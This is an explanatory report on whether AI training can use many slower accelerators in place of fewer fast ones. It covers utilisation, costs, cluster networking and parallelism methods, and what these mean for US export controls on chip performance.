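# Many slower chips or fewer faster ones: distributed AI training and controls on chip performance

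## What changes when a training run uses many slow chips instead of a few fast ones?

Developers train large AI models on accelerators, chips designed for the matrix arithmetic that makes up almost all of a neural network's computation. The main families are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend processors. One chip would take far too long to train a large model, so developers connect thousands into a cluster. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "cluster" for any amount of computing power that works as a single system, even when its parts are far apart.

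Slicing means replacing a few fast chips with a larger number of slower ones that have the same total peak throughput, the theoretical maximum number of operations per second. The cluster of slower chips may still take longer to train a model, because it has to divide the work more finely and synchronize more partial results. The size of that penalty matters to chip buyers and to governments. The United States restricts exports of AI chips largely by the performance of the individual chip, so a buyer who can make up for slower chips by using more of them can get around the limit.

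### One training step

A language model consists of layers of adjustable numbers, called parameters. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide from the AI company Hugging Face, describes training as a repeated cycle of three steps. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of text through the layers, and the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word). In the backward pass, the chips calculate a gradient for every parameter, which is how the prediction error would change if that parameter changed slightly. Finally, the optimiser uses the gradients to update the parameters.

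In ordinary training, each step starts from the parameters updated in the previous one, so extra chips cannot start the next step early. They help only by dividing the work within a step. Each chip handles part of the text or part of the model, and the chips must combine their results before updating the parameters. The text that the whole cluster processes between two updates is called the global batch, and the playbook gives its usual size as 4 to 60 million tokens.

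### Four properties of a chip

Peak throughput is the number of operations per second (FLOP/s) that a chip could perform if it never waited for data. Nvidia's H100 (2022) has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers, according to SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*. Even well-written software falls short of this peak. *All About Rooflines* (Austin, Douglas, Frostig and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of a Google DeepMind textbook, puts the usual maximum for an H100 at 80 to 85% of the claimed figure.

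The minimum number of chips needed to hold a model during training depends on how much memory each chip has. In the common mix of number formats, training needs 16 bytes for each parameter: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the parameter and 8 for the optimiser's running averages. The playbook's total for a model with 405 billion parameters is 6,480 GB. An H100 has 80 GB, so this takes at least 81 H100s, not counting the memory needed for intermediate results (activations) from the forward pass.

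Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between a chip's memory and its arithmetic units. An H100 can perform about 300 16-bit operations in the time it takes to load one byte. If a calculation performs fewer operations than that per byte loaded, the arithmetic units sit idle part of the time.

Link speed, the rate at which chips exchange data, has two levels. Chips in a scale-up domain share very fast links and work almost as one machine. A slower scale-out network joins these domains into a cluster. An H100 can send 450 GB per second to the seven others in its domain, but only 50 GB per second (400 gigabits) to chips outside it. For Nvidia's later B200, the speed falls from 900 to 50 GB per second, a factor of 18, according to SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*.

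The table compares the H100 with two 2026 chips, Rubin and the Ascend 950DT. The Rubin figures come from Nvidia, and the Ascend figures come from Huawei's product page and the roadmap reported in Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. Except for SemiAnalysis's compilation for the H100, all the figures are the manufacturers' own, and none was measured in a training run.

| | Nvidia H100 | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Nvidia Rubin |
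|---|---|---|---|
| Peak throughput, 16-bit (trillion FLOP/s) | 989 | – | 4,000 |
| Peak throughput, 8-bit (trillion FLOP/s) | 1,979 | about 920 to 1,000 | 17,500 |
| Memory capacity | 80 GB | 96 GB (144 GB on the roadmap) | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| Link speed in the scale-up domain | 0.45 TB/s each way | 2 TB/s | 3 TB/s |
| Chips in the scale-up domain | 8 | up to 8,192 | 72 |

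The link speeds are only roughly comparable, because Nvidia's figure for Rubin adds both directions together. Published figures for the same chip can also differ. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives Rubin a memory bandwidth of 22 TB/s.

A claim that a chip is "four times slower" must therefore specify the number format. An H100 has about a quarter of Rubin's peak throughput in 16-bit arithmetic and about a ninth in 8-bit arithmetic. A slower chip can also be easier to keep busy. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has far less memory bandwidth than Nvidia's Rubin, but more relative to its peak 8-bit throughput. Dividing throughput by bandwidth in the table shows that the Ascend must perform about 250 8-bit operations per byte loaded to reach its peak, compared with about 910 for Rubin.

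### From operations to days

Two formulas connect these properties to the length of a training run. The first estimates the amount of arithmetic:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, another chapter of the DeepMind textbook, derives the factor of 6 from matrix multiplication. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 operations. The backward pass computes two sets of gradients, one for the parameters and one for the layer's inputs. Each set takes as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4.

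The formula leaves out attention, the part of the model that compares tokens with one another. With the usual proportions, attention adds a fraction equal to the sequence length divided by eight times the model's width, or one eighth for a sequence of 8,192 tokens in a model 8,192 numbers wide. A fuller count in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) was 1.12 to 1.20 times the formula's result for three Llama 2 models. The formula is still accurate enough for comparing clusters, since both would train the same model. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel blocks, the formula should count only the parameters each token uses, but memory still has to hold all the model's parameters.

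The second formula turns arithmetic into time:

training time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × peak throughput × utilisation)

Utilisation, which papers call model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), is the share of peak throughput that goes into the model's own arithmetic, excluding repeated work. When memory runs short, software can discard activations and compute them again during the backward pass. In the set-up of *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021), this added one forward pass, which raised the total from 6 to about 8 operations per parameter and token. A chip can therefore be constantly busy while spending about a quarter of its operations on repeated work.

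For example, training a model with 405 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, according to the first formula. The fast chip has a peak of 4,000 trillion FLOP/s, like Rubin in 16-bit arithmetic, and the slow chip has a peak of 1,000 trillion, close to an H100. The utilisation figures are assumptions.

| Chips | Peak per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | Utilisation | Training time |
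|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 fast | 4,000 | 40% | 66 days |
| 16,000 slow | 1,000 | 40% | 66 days |
| 16,000 slow | 1,000 | 32% | 82 days |
| 20,000 slow | 1,000 | 32% | 66 days |
| 32,000 slow | 1,000 | 20% | 66 days |

At equal utilisation, a chip four times slower needs exactly four times as many chips. If utilisation falls from 40% to 32%, it needs five times as many, and at 20% eight times. In general, the number of slow chips per fast chip is the ratio of their peak speeds multiplied by the ratio of their utilisations, fast over slow in both. (The formula leaves out time lost to breakdowns.)

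Utilisation tends to fall when a run is split across more chips, because each chip's share of the work shrinks faster than the amount of data it has to exchange. *All About Rooflines* gives upper and lower bounds on how long a step takes. If a chip needs 5 seconds for arithmetic and 3 seconds for communication, the step takes 5 seconds when the two overlap perfectly and 8 when they do not overlap at all. Once communication takes longer than arithmetic, the chip is idle part of the time even with perfect overlap. Careless data movement within a single chip can also cut it to a tenth of its rated speed, according to *How to Scale Your Model*, the introduction to the same textbook.

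The two clusters also differ in how their chips are linked, which total throughput doesn't measure. In the example, 4,000 Rubin chips fill about 56 scale-up domains of 72 chips each, while 16,000 H100s fill 2,000 domains of eight. One copy of the model needs 6,480 GB of memory, which takes at least 23 Rubin chips or 81 H100s. The Rubin chips fit inside one domain, but the H100s spread over eleven. Much more of the H100s' traffic may therefore have to cross the slow network between domains, depending on how the developer divides the model. The extra traffic is due to the small domains rather than the slower chips, and a maker of slow chips can build large domains.

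According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia says that a Rubin rack can train mixture-of-experts models with a quarter of the GPUs that its predecessor, Blackwell, requires, while Rubin's peak throughput in 4-bit training is 3.5 times Blackwell's. If both figures describe the same run in the same time, Blackwell's utilisation, the share of peak throughput it achieves, would be about an eighth lower than Rubin's. That penalty is modest, but the comparison covers only two successive generations from one maker, which has an interest in reporting a low count for its newer chips.

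### Slicing as an open problem

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) lists the efficiency and cost of slicing as an open problem in its discussion of which chip and cluster specifications a rule should use. Efficiency here means the ratio of the two utilisations. Cost depends on that ratio and on the expense of buying the extra chips and their network and powering and running them.

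A limit on each chip's performance caps peak throughput, one term of the training-time formula, but not the number of chips. If splitting a run across more chips lost no efficiency, the limit would only change what a buyer orders, but if the loss were severe enough, the limit would work almost like a ban on large training runs. Regulators have long known that the number of chips matters. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, summarizes the thinking behind the 2022 export controls as "performance = quality × quantity". Reuel and colleagues note that in 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public for technical ways to stop chips "being used in conjunction with large numbers of other such items" to train models of concern.

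*Whack-a-Chip* (2024) argues that hardware thresholds "can be overcome through better software", and cites Chinese laboratories that trained strong models on chips below the thresholds. It also argues that major Chinese firms still obtained restricted chips. That access weakens export controls in a different way from better software, and makes it harder to tell how much the laboratories achieved with slower chips alone.

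### Three cases that are easy to confuse

Discussions of "distributed training" often mix three situations, which put different terms of the formula under strain.

Using many slower chips in one building is slicing in the strict sense. Each chip has low peak throughput, but the links between chips can be as good as the builder can make them. Huawei is taking this approach. Tom's Hardware reports that the company concedes its processors cannot match Nvidia's one for one and plans clusters of hundreds of thousands of them. These clusters are built from Atlas 950 SuperPoDs, each with up to 8,192 Ascend chips in about 160 cabinets. Huawei designed each SuperPoD to behave as one logical computer, according to TechRadar's *Huawei debuts its Atlas 950 AI SuperPoD at MWC 2026*. A full SuperPoD has about the same rated 8-bit throughput as 470 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, or six and a half of Nvidia's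 racks. Its actual throughput in training depends on utilisation, which the ratings do not include.

**Chips of normal speed with weaker links** have the same peak throughput, so only utilisation is at risk. The standard example is Nvidia's A800, a version of its A100 for the Chinese market with the same arithmetic speed but links cut from 600 to 400 GB per second. Reuel and colleagues mention it in connection with loopholes in the export rules. The loss can be small. In the step with 5 seconds of arithmetic and 3 of communication, links slower by a third raise communication time to 4.5 seconds. The step still takes 5 seconds if communication overlaps perfectly with arithmetic, and grows from 8 to 9.5 seconds if there is no overlap.

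When chips are spread over several sites, the connections between sites are slower than the links within them, and distance adds delay, however fast the chips are. Sastry and colleagues give this as the reason AI clusters usually sit in one large data centre. Reuel and colleagues therefore treat decentralised training as a separate question from slicing. Feasibility may also depend on the kind of site. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which proposes chips with built-in controls on their use, says it is uncertain whether training across data centres is feasible, but considers training across large numbers of home computers unlikely ever to be feasible. It limits that judgement to models that are very powerful for their time, so the judgement does not cover small models.

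## When do many slower chips cost less?

Whether slicing saves money depends on each chip's full cost as well as its speed and utilisation. The full cost has three parts: the purchase price, the electricity it uses over its working life, and the overhead, meaning its share of the server, network, building and cooling. The slower chips are cheaper only if

full cost of slow chip ÷ full cost of fast chip < relative speed × relative utilisation

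Both terms on the right are ratios of the slow chip's figure to the fast chip's. To save money, a chip with a quarter of the peak throughput and the same utilisation must cost less than a quarter as much, including overhead and electricity. If it reaches only three quarters of the fast chip's utilisation, it must cost less than 3/16 as much, or about 19%. The rule assumes that both clusters finish the run in the same time and that both kinds of chip last equally long.

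### A worked example

The figures below are assumptions that illustrate the rule, and they don't describe real products. Each chip runs at full power for four years, and electricity costs $0.08 per kilowatt-hour (kWh).

| | Fast chip | Slow chip |
|---|---|---|
| Peak throughput (trillion FLOP/s) | 1,000 | 250 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 30% |
| Useful throughput (trillion FLOP/s) | 400 | 75 |
| Purchase price | $30,000 | $5,000 |
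| Overhead | $10,000 | $6,000 |
| Power | 1.4 kW | 0.6 kW |
| Electricity over four years | $3,924 | $1,682 |
| Full cost | $43,924 | $12,682 |

Matching the fast chip's useful throughput takes 5.33 slow chips, which cost about $67,600 in all, or 54% more than the fast chip. They cost more even though the slow chip's list price is only $20 per trillion FLOP/s of peak throughput, compared with $30 for the fast one. The rule gives the same result, since the slow chip's full cost is 29% of the fast chip's, above the limit of 19%.

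Buying 5.33 slow chips costs $26,700, less than the $30,000 for one fast chip. But the slow chips cost more in total, because overhead rises from $10,000 to $32,000 and electricity from about $3,900 to $9,000. At these overhead and electricity costs, a slow chip would have to sell for about $550 to break even.

The next table changes the slow chip's overhead and utilisation and leaves everything else the same.

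| Overhead per slow chip | Utilisation of slow chip | Slow chips per fast chip | Cost compared with the fast chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6,000 | 30% | 5.33 | 54% more |
| $6,000 | 40% | 4 | 15% more |
| $2,000 | 30% | 5.33 | 5% more |
| $2,000 | 40% | 4 | 21% less |

In this example, the buyer needs both low overhead and equal utilisation to save money. Either one alone removes most of the extra cost, but the slow chips still cost more.

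### Why a slower chip can be cheaper

At listed prices, slower chips often provide more computing per dollar. Jiang, Glušac and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing Cluster Efficiency to LLM Serving*, divided each chip's peak 8-bit throughput by its price. For every $1,000, Nvidia's RTX 4090, a consumer card, provides 413 trillion FLOP/s, while its B200 and H100 data-centre chips provide 129 trillion and 72 trillion. Part of the gap probably exists because Nvidia can charge data-centre customers more. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, describes Nvidia's margins on AI chips as relatively high.

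For training, the consumer cards' advantage is smaller than these peak figures suggest. The cards reach their listed 8-bit speeds only when they add up results in 16-bit numbers, and Nvidia halves their speed when they use more precise 32-bit sums. *Puro-2B* (2026), which describes training a small language model on RTX 5090 cards, puts their compute per dollar at about 2.7 times that of Nvidia's H200, compared with about 7 times in Jiang and colleagues' peak figures.

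Within Nvidia's data-centre range, the slower chip often costs more per operation. Epoch AI compares chips by peak performance per dollar, multiplying each chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers so that a 4-bit operation counts half as much as an 8-bit one. In data up to the end of 2025, Nvidia's GB300 provides 2.33 times as much performance per dollar as the H100. The H20, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for China, with much slower arithmetic, provides only 0.32 times as much. The GB300's lead depends partly on 4-bit arithmetic. If only its 8-bit speed counted, it would provide about 1.55 times as much per dollar as the H100.

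**Manufacturing yield** favours small chips. A factory prints many chips on a wafer, a disc of silicon, and then cuts it into dies. A large die is more likely than a small one to contain a defect. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022) gives a widely used formula for the share of dies that work:

yield = (1 + D × S ÷ c)^(−c)

Here D is the number of defects per unit area, S is the die area, and c describes how strongly the defects cluster. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 0.1 defects per square centimetre and c is 3. An 800 mm² die then has a yield of 49% and a 200 mm² die has a yield of 82%, so a given area of working silicon costs about 40% less in small dies. The larger die is near the practical maximum, since a standard lithography exposure can cover at most 858 mm², according to *CATCH* (2025).

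Silicon makes up only a small part of the price, though. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated in 2020 that a die of about 600 mm² cost $238 to make on a 5-nanometre (5 nm) process. eeNews Europe's *AI report compares 5nm and earlier node wafer costs* puts the total at $426 with design, packaging and testing. An H100 sold for about $26,000 in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The comparison is rough because CSET's figures leave out high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with the processor, which Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* calls the most expensive component. Still, saving 40% on a few hundred dollars of silicon would barely change a $26,000 price.

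A manufacturer can also get the better yield of small dies without selling slower chips, by joining several dies in one package. Nvidia's B300 already contains two processor dies. *ChipLight* (2026) modelled training clusters with a fixed total throughput of 8 million trillion FLOP/s and optical links between packages. Cutting each die to a quarter of its size lowered the cost of the cluster by about 23%, and putting more dies into each package also lowered it. The cheapest designs therefore tend to put many small dies in each package rather than use many slow chips.

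Older chips cost less, but the discount is often smaller than the loss in speed. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gives the median cloud rent for an eight-chip server as $22.58 an hour with H200s and $41.24 with the newer B300s. The H200 server costs 55% as much but has only 44% of the peak 8-bit speed, so the renter pays about 23% more per operation.

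For a company that already owns old chips, the price to use in the break-even rule is what they would fetch if sold or rented out, because the company cannot recover what it paid for them. On this basis, Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, can still be worth running. IFP gives a V100 server a peak of 1,000 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s and a maximum power of 3.5 kW, so its electricity costs at most $0.28 an hour at $0.08 per kWh. Renting the same peak throughput on B300s would cost about $2.29 an hour, if a B300 is half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit. The owner therefore has a reason to keep the old server as long as it has spare space and power. Developers stop using chips for their largest models before the chips stop being worth running. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it.

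**Lower clock speeds** save energy because they let a chip run at a lower voltage. A chip's dynamic power, the power it uses to switch its transistors, is proportional to the square of the voltage times the clock frequency. Throughput is proportional to the frequency alone, so the energy per operation is proportional to the voltage squared. If voltage and frequency both fall by 20%, throughput also falls by 20%, but dynamic power falls by 49% and the energy per operation by 36%.

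This saving rarely pays for the extra chips. Suppose the operator of the fast chips in the worked example slows them by 20% and buys 25% more of them to compensate. Even if all their power is dynamic, the operator saves about $1,400 on electricity for each original chip but spends another $10,000 on hardware and overhead. A slower clock makes more sense when the chips are very cheap or when a site cannot get more electricity.

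### What makes each extra chip expensive

Every chip needs other equipment to run, and much of that equipment costs nearly as much for a slow chip as for a fast one. *Chiplet Cloud* (2023) includes the package, circuit board, power supply, heatsink, fans, Ethernet controller and control processor, as well as the silicon, in its estimates of the cost of AI supercomputers.

According to IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), an Nvidia H20 card cost $10,000 to $13,000 and a server with eight of them about $150,000, or 13 times the price of one card. An H200 card cost $40,000 to $55,000 and an eight-card server $400,000 to $500,000, about 10 times the card price. After subtracting the cards at mid-range prices, the other equipment in the server cost roughly $7,000 per chip for the H20 and $9,000 for the H200. These estimates are uncertain because the price ranges are wide,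 but the equipment costs per chip are clearly much closer than the card prices. The estimates exclude the network between servers and the building.

Overhead is also large for the cheap chips in Jiang and colleagues' comparison. Tenstorrent, a maker of low-priced AI chips, lists its Blackhole card at $1,399, but in the cost model each Blackhole chip in Tenstorrent's Galaxy server costs $5,000. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 costs $8,565 as a card and $28,137 per GPU in an eight-GPU server. In both cases the card price is less than a third of the cost per chip in a server.

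If the slow chip comes from an older manufacturing process, it also uses more energy. According to estimates compiled in *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, a transistor on a 12 nm process uses about 2.3 times as much power as one on a 5 nm process and costs 1.9 times as much.

Sources disagree about the manufacturing cost. CSET's model prices a wafer at $9,346 on a 7 nm process and $16,988 on a 5 nm one, but the 5 nm wafer holds more chips, so the cost per chip is almost the same, at $233 and $238. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports on a chart by Milind Shah of Google in which the cost per transistor has stayed flat or risen since the 28 nm process. If Shah is right, a chip on an older process may cost no more to make than a new one with the same number of transistors, and its main disadvantages are that it uses more energy and is larger.

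A good chip design can make up for some of the disadvantage of an older manufacturing process. *Defying Moore* models a move from 12 nm to 3 nm and finds that it speeds up typical AI workloads by at most a factor of 2.9, well below the factor of 8 that three generations of Moore's law would suggest. Memory bandwidth, which the process does not determine, limits some of the work. The article also argues that a specialised 12 nm chip could outperform the A100 and H100. That claim is based on a modelled design, Galileo, and on training within a single machine, so it does not establish what a cluster of such chips would cost.

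### Estimates for older and cut-down chips

The best-known early estimate comes from the CSET report that contains the wafer prices, *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* (2020) by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann. It estimates that the overall costs and slowdowns from using older AI chips are at least ten times those of state-of-the-art ones. CSET attributes this mainly to electricity, since older transistors are larger and slower and use more power.

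*Why AI Chips Matter* (Khan, 2020) explains that the factor of ten compares chips of similar design over a three-year life, and that "state-of-the-art" covers every process of 16 nm or smaller. The A100, H100 and H20 would all count as state-of-the-art by that definition. The estimate was meant for chips several generations behind, so it is of little use for judging a recent chip whose maker has reduced its speed. Energy use also differs between recent generations, but by less. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, which is four years older.

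IFP's two reports from late 2025 cover the more relevant case. IFP opposes selling these chips to China, and a small cost penalty supports its argument that Chinese developers could use them to match American clusters. But it publishes its assumptions, so readers can vary them.

The first report compares the B300, which has two processor dies, with the B30A, a one-die version that Nvidia planned for China. According to press reports, the B30A would have half the B300's performance and cost about $22,500, a little under half the B300's price of $53,000. IFP estimates that a server with eight B30As would cost 55% as much as one with eight B300s, based on the ratios of server price to card price for the H20 and H200. It assumes that network costs grow in proportion to the number of chips and that the two clusters reach equal utilisation. It uses Epoch AI's data on 41 clusters for the shares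 of servers, networking and energy in the cost of a B300 cluster.

The table shows how these assumptions combine. Each multiple is the cost of matching a B300 cluster's peak throughput. The last column applies the same method to the H200, comparing 8-bit throughput and using the rents, speeds and power figures in IFP's second report.

| Cost item | Share of B300 cluster's cost | Multiple for B30A | Multiple for H200 |
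|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 71% | 1.1 | 1.23 |
| Network between servers | 19% | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| Energy | 10% | 0.8 | 1.52 |
| Whole cluster | 100% | 1.24 | about 1.45 |

IFP rounds the B30A's penalty to about 20% and puts the H200's at around 50%. It describes both as high-level estimates.

For the B30A, the network accounts for most of the penalty. If connecting each B30A to the network cost half as much, the B30A cluster would cost only about 5% more than the B300 cluster. The energy assumption has less effect. IFP bases it on the H20 server, which uses 41% as much power as an H200 server, but the H20 lost far more of its arithmetic speed than the B30A would. If the B30A used half as much power as the B300, the penalty would rise from 24% to 26%.

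Utilisation has a larger effect. IFP sees little reason for it to differ between the B30A and the B300, because the two chips have similar ratios of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth and American laboratories already train on chips that vary as much. But if the B30A cluster's utilisation were a tenth lower, its cost penalty would grow from 24% to about 38%.

The number format matters even more for the H200. The B300 can do 4-bit arithmetic three times as fast as 8-bit, and the H200 doesn't support 4-bit arithmetic. With IFP's inputs, an H200 cluster would cost more than four times as much as a B300 cluster that trained entirely in 4-bit numbers. IFP knew of no frontier developer that had trained this way at scale by December 2025.

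The same method shows why very slow chips look so expensive. If both chips train in 16-bit arithmetic, it takes 18 V100 servers to match one B300 server, and the V100 cluster costs about five times as much as an equivalent B300 cluster. The network accounts for two thirds of that cost, and energy for less than a tenth. This calculation overstates the difference, because nobody would connect V100s to the same expensive network as B300s. Even so, for chips this slow, networking can cost more than the electricity that Khan and Mann emphasised.

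### What buyers choose when no rule limits them

Computer builders debated whether to use many slow processors long before AI accelerators existed. IBM's Blue Gene/L, which led the world ranking of supercomputers from 2004 until 2008, joined tens of thousands of processors that ran at only 700 MHz. Their low power let IBM pack them densely, and IBM built special networks to connect them. Urs Hölzle of Google argued for fewer, faster processors in data centres in a 2010 note, *Brawny Cores Still Beat Wimpy Cores, Most of the Time*, because slower processors need more supporting hardware and programmers must spend more effort dividing the work among them. He thought slower processors became hard to justify once each core was less than about half as fast as the best ordinary ones. Hölzle was writing about the servers behind internet services, so his threshold does not carry over directly to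 training, which divides into equal parts more easily.

Google and Amazon are now the clearest examples of large buyers that choose chips with less throughput than Nvidia's best. Google designs its own TPUs, and Amazon designs its own Trainium chips. The TPU family has included smaller "e" versions, such as the v5e, which has less than half the peak throughput of the v5p. IFP mentions that Google uses TPUs and Anthropic uses Trainium to train frontier models.

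In Epoch AI's comparison, the TPU v6e provides 5.88 times as much peak performance per dollar as the H100, and Trainium2 4.38 times, compared with 2.33 times for the GB300. Epoch AI warns that the comparison favors Google and Amazon because it counts what they pay their manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include its own margin. If the H100 sold for 4.4 times what it costs Nvidia to procure, the margin would account for Trainium2's entire lead over the H100. The figures show that a company can save a great deal by designing its own chips, but not how much of the saving comes from making each chip slower.

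For an outside customer, the relevant price is the rent. *Fine-Tuning and Serving Gemma 4 31B on Google Cloud TPU* (2026) ran the same fine-tuning job, a short round of further training, on a TPU v5p machine and on a GPU machine at Google's on-demand prices. The TPU machine took 3.34 hours and cost $56, while the GPU machine took 5.39 hours and cost $119. Serving the model cost almost the same per hour on a v6e machine as on the GPU machine. One job can't show which chip is cheaper in general, and the TPU run used the larger "p" version, but the result does show that some of Google's cost advantage can reach customers.

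Most of the money still goes to the fastest chips. In the last quarter of 2025, the GB200 and GB300 accounted for about four fifths of the spending in Epoch AI's data, $47.5 billion out of $60.1 billion. These purchases depend on software and supply as well as cost, but such a strong preference for the fastest chips would be hard to explain if using many slower ones were generally cheaper.

Small projects can benefit more easily from cheap chips, because their models need memory from fewer chips at once. *Puro-2B* chose RTX 5090s after a cost analysis, even though the cards have little memory and lack NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips. At 16 bytes per parameter, a model with 2 billion parameters needs about 32 GB during training, which is the memory of one RTX 5090. The 405-billion-parameter model from the earlier example would need at least 203 of these cards to hold a single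 copy, and they would have to exchange data over slow links.

Jiang and colleagues measured how much the links between chips affect cost, though for serving models rather than training them. They compared Tenstorrent's chips with RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, and one of the authors works for Tenstorrent. With a small model, one Tenstorrent chip produced 0.52 times as many tokens per dollar as one GPU. Eight Tenstorrent chips joined by fast links produced 1.54 times as many tokens per dollar as eight GPUs, partly because the GPUs, which lack NVLink, spent half of each generation step communicating. With three larger models, Tenstorrent's full server produced 1.07 to 2.24 times as many tokens per dollar as the GPU server. When the researchers emulated slow network links between the same Tenstorrent chips, throughput fell by 23.5% to 67.4% and the cost advantage disappeared in every configuration.

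## How is one training run divided among chips, and how much data must they exchange?

Engineers can split a training run along four dimensions: the text in a batch, the width of each layer, the number of layers and, in mixture-of-experts models, the parallel blocks called experts. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) argue that these are the only four, because a single matrix multiplication can be split only by batch or by width, and any further division has to give different multiplications to different chips.

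Each way of splitting a training run creates different traffic between chips. Large runs combine several methods, and the best combination depends mainly on which traffic can cross the slow scale-out network. Sharded data parallelism, in the second row of the table, splits the batch as ordinary data parallelism does but uses less memory.

| Method | What each chip holds | What it sends | How often | Links it needs |
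|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The whole model | Gradients | Once per update | Scale-out network, if the batch is large enough |
| Sharded data parallelism | A slice of every layer, for storage only | Parameters and gradients | At every layer, in both passes | Scale-out network, if the batch is large enough |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer, for storage and arithmetic | Activations | Several times per layer, for each piece of the batch | Scale-up domain |
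| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | Activations | At each boundary between groups of layers | Scale-out network |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts | Activations | Twice per expert layer, in both passes | Preferably a scale-up domain |

### Data parallelism

In data parallelism, every chip has a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the global batch. The chips exchange nothing during the forward pass. In the backward pass, each chip calculates gradients from its own text. The chips then have to add these gradients together, or each copy would receive a different update.

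The chips combine their gradients with an all-reduce, which gives every chip the sum of all the chips' gradients. A common method arranges the chips in a ring. With four chips, each one cuts its gradients into four pieces. In each of three rounds, every chip sends one piece to the next chip, which adds its own numbers for that piece and passes the sum on in the next round. After three rounds, each chip holds the finished sum for one piece. Three more rounds carry the finished pieces around the ring until every chip has all four.

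Each of the four chips sends six pieces, which total 1.5 times the size of its gradients. With n chips, each sends 2(n − 1) pieces that are 1/n the size of its gradients, for a total close to twice their size when n is large. A 16-bit gradient takes 2 bytes, so for a model with N parameters each chip sends about 4N bytes. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that this is the minimum if the chips do the adding themselves. Network switches that can add numbers in transit roughly halve the amount each chip sends.

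Adding chips therefore barely changes how much data each one sends, which is 3.5N bytes in a ring of eight and almost exactly 4N in a ring of thousands. But it reduces the arithmetic each chip does, because the same batch is split among more of them.

### The smallest workable batch

Suppose each chip processes b tokens per update. Its peak throughput is f, and u is the utilisation it would reach if communication took no time, so its useful speed is fu. At 6 operations per parameter and token, its arithmetic takes

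6Nb ÷ (fu) seconds

If its link carries B bytes per second, the exchange of gradients takes

4N ÷ B seconds

The exchange can run in the background as long as it takes no longer than the arithmetic. N appears on both sides and cancels out, so the size of the model doesn't matter:

b ≥ (2/3) × fu ÷ B

Multiplying by the number of chips gives the smallest global batch that keeps the whole cluster busy. If F is the cluster's total useful speed, then

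smallest global batch = (2/3) × F ÷ B

The speed of the individual chip has dropped out. Only the cluster's total speed and the speed of each chip's link remain.

A cluster with a total useful speed of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about that of 25,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, would train the 405-billion-parameter model from the earlier example in about six weeks. With links of 50 GB per second, it would need a global batch of about 133 million tokens. The table compares different chips and links.

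| Cluster | Number of chips | Link per chip | Tokens per chip | Smallest global batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast chips | 25,000 | 50 GB/s | 5,333 | 133 million |
| Chips four times slower, same links | 100,000 | 50 GB/s | 1,333 | 133 million |
| Fast chips, links four times slower | 25,000 | 12.5 GB/s | 21,333 | 533 million |
| Chips and links four times slower | 100,000 | 12.5 GB/s | 5,333 | 533 million |
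| Fast chips, each model copy split over 64 | 25,000 | 50 GB/s | 83 | 2.1 million |

If the slower chips have the same links as the faster ones, the smallest batch stays the same, but the buyer pays for four times as many links. If the buyer instead divides the original network capacity among the slower chips, each gets a quarter of the link speed and the smallest batch rises to 533 million tokens. Both batch sizes are above the usual 4 to 60 million tokens, and the critical batch size limits how far developers can usefully exceed that range.

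Splitting each copy of the model over 64 chips brings the batch back into the usual range. Each chip then holds 1/64 of the parameters and sends 1/64 of the gradients. Each group of 64 chips needs as many tokens as one chip needed before, and there is only one group for every 64 chips, so the total batch is 64 times smaller.

*How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, another chapter of the Google DeepMind textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, works through a similar case for the TPU v5p. Up to 8,960 of these chips share fast links in a pod, while the Ethernet between pods provides only 6.25 GB per second for each chip. If the model is divided among the chips of a pod, each pod needs a batch of only about 71,000 tokens, or 8 per chip in a full pod.

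The derivation assumes that communication can run during the entire step without slowing the arithmetic. How To Scale Your Model assumes that the gradient exchange can overlap only with the backward pass, because gradients don't exist before then. The backward pass accounts for four of the six operations per parameter and token, so the factor of 2/3 becomes 1, and the batch in the example rises from 133 million to 200 million tokens.

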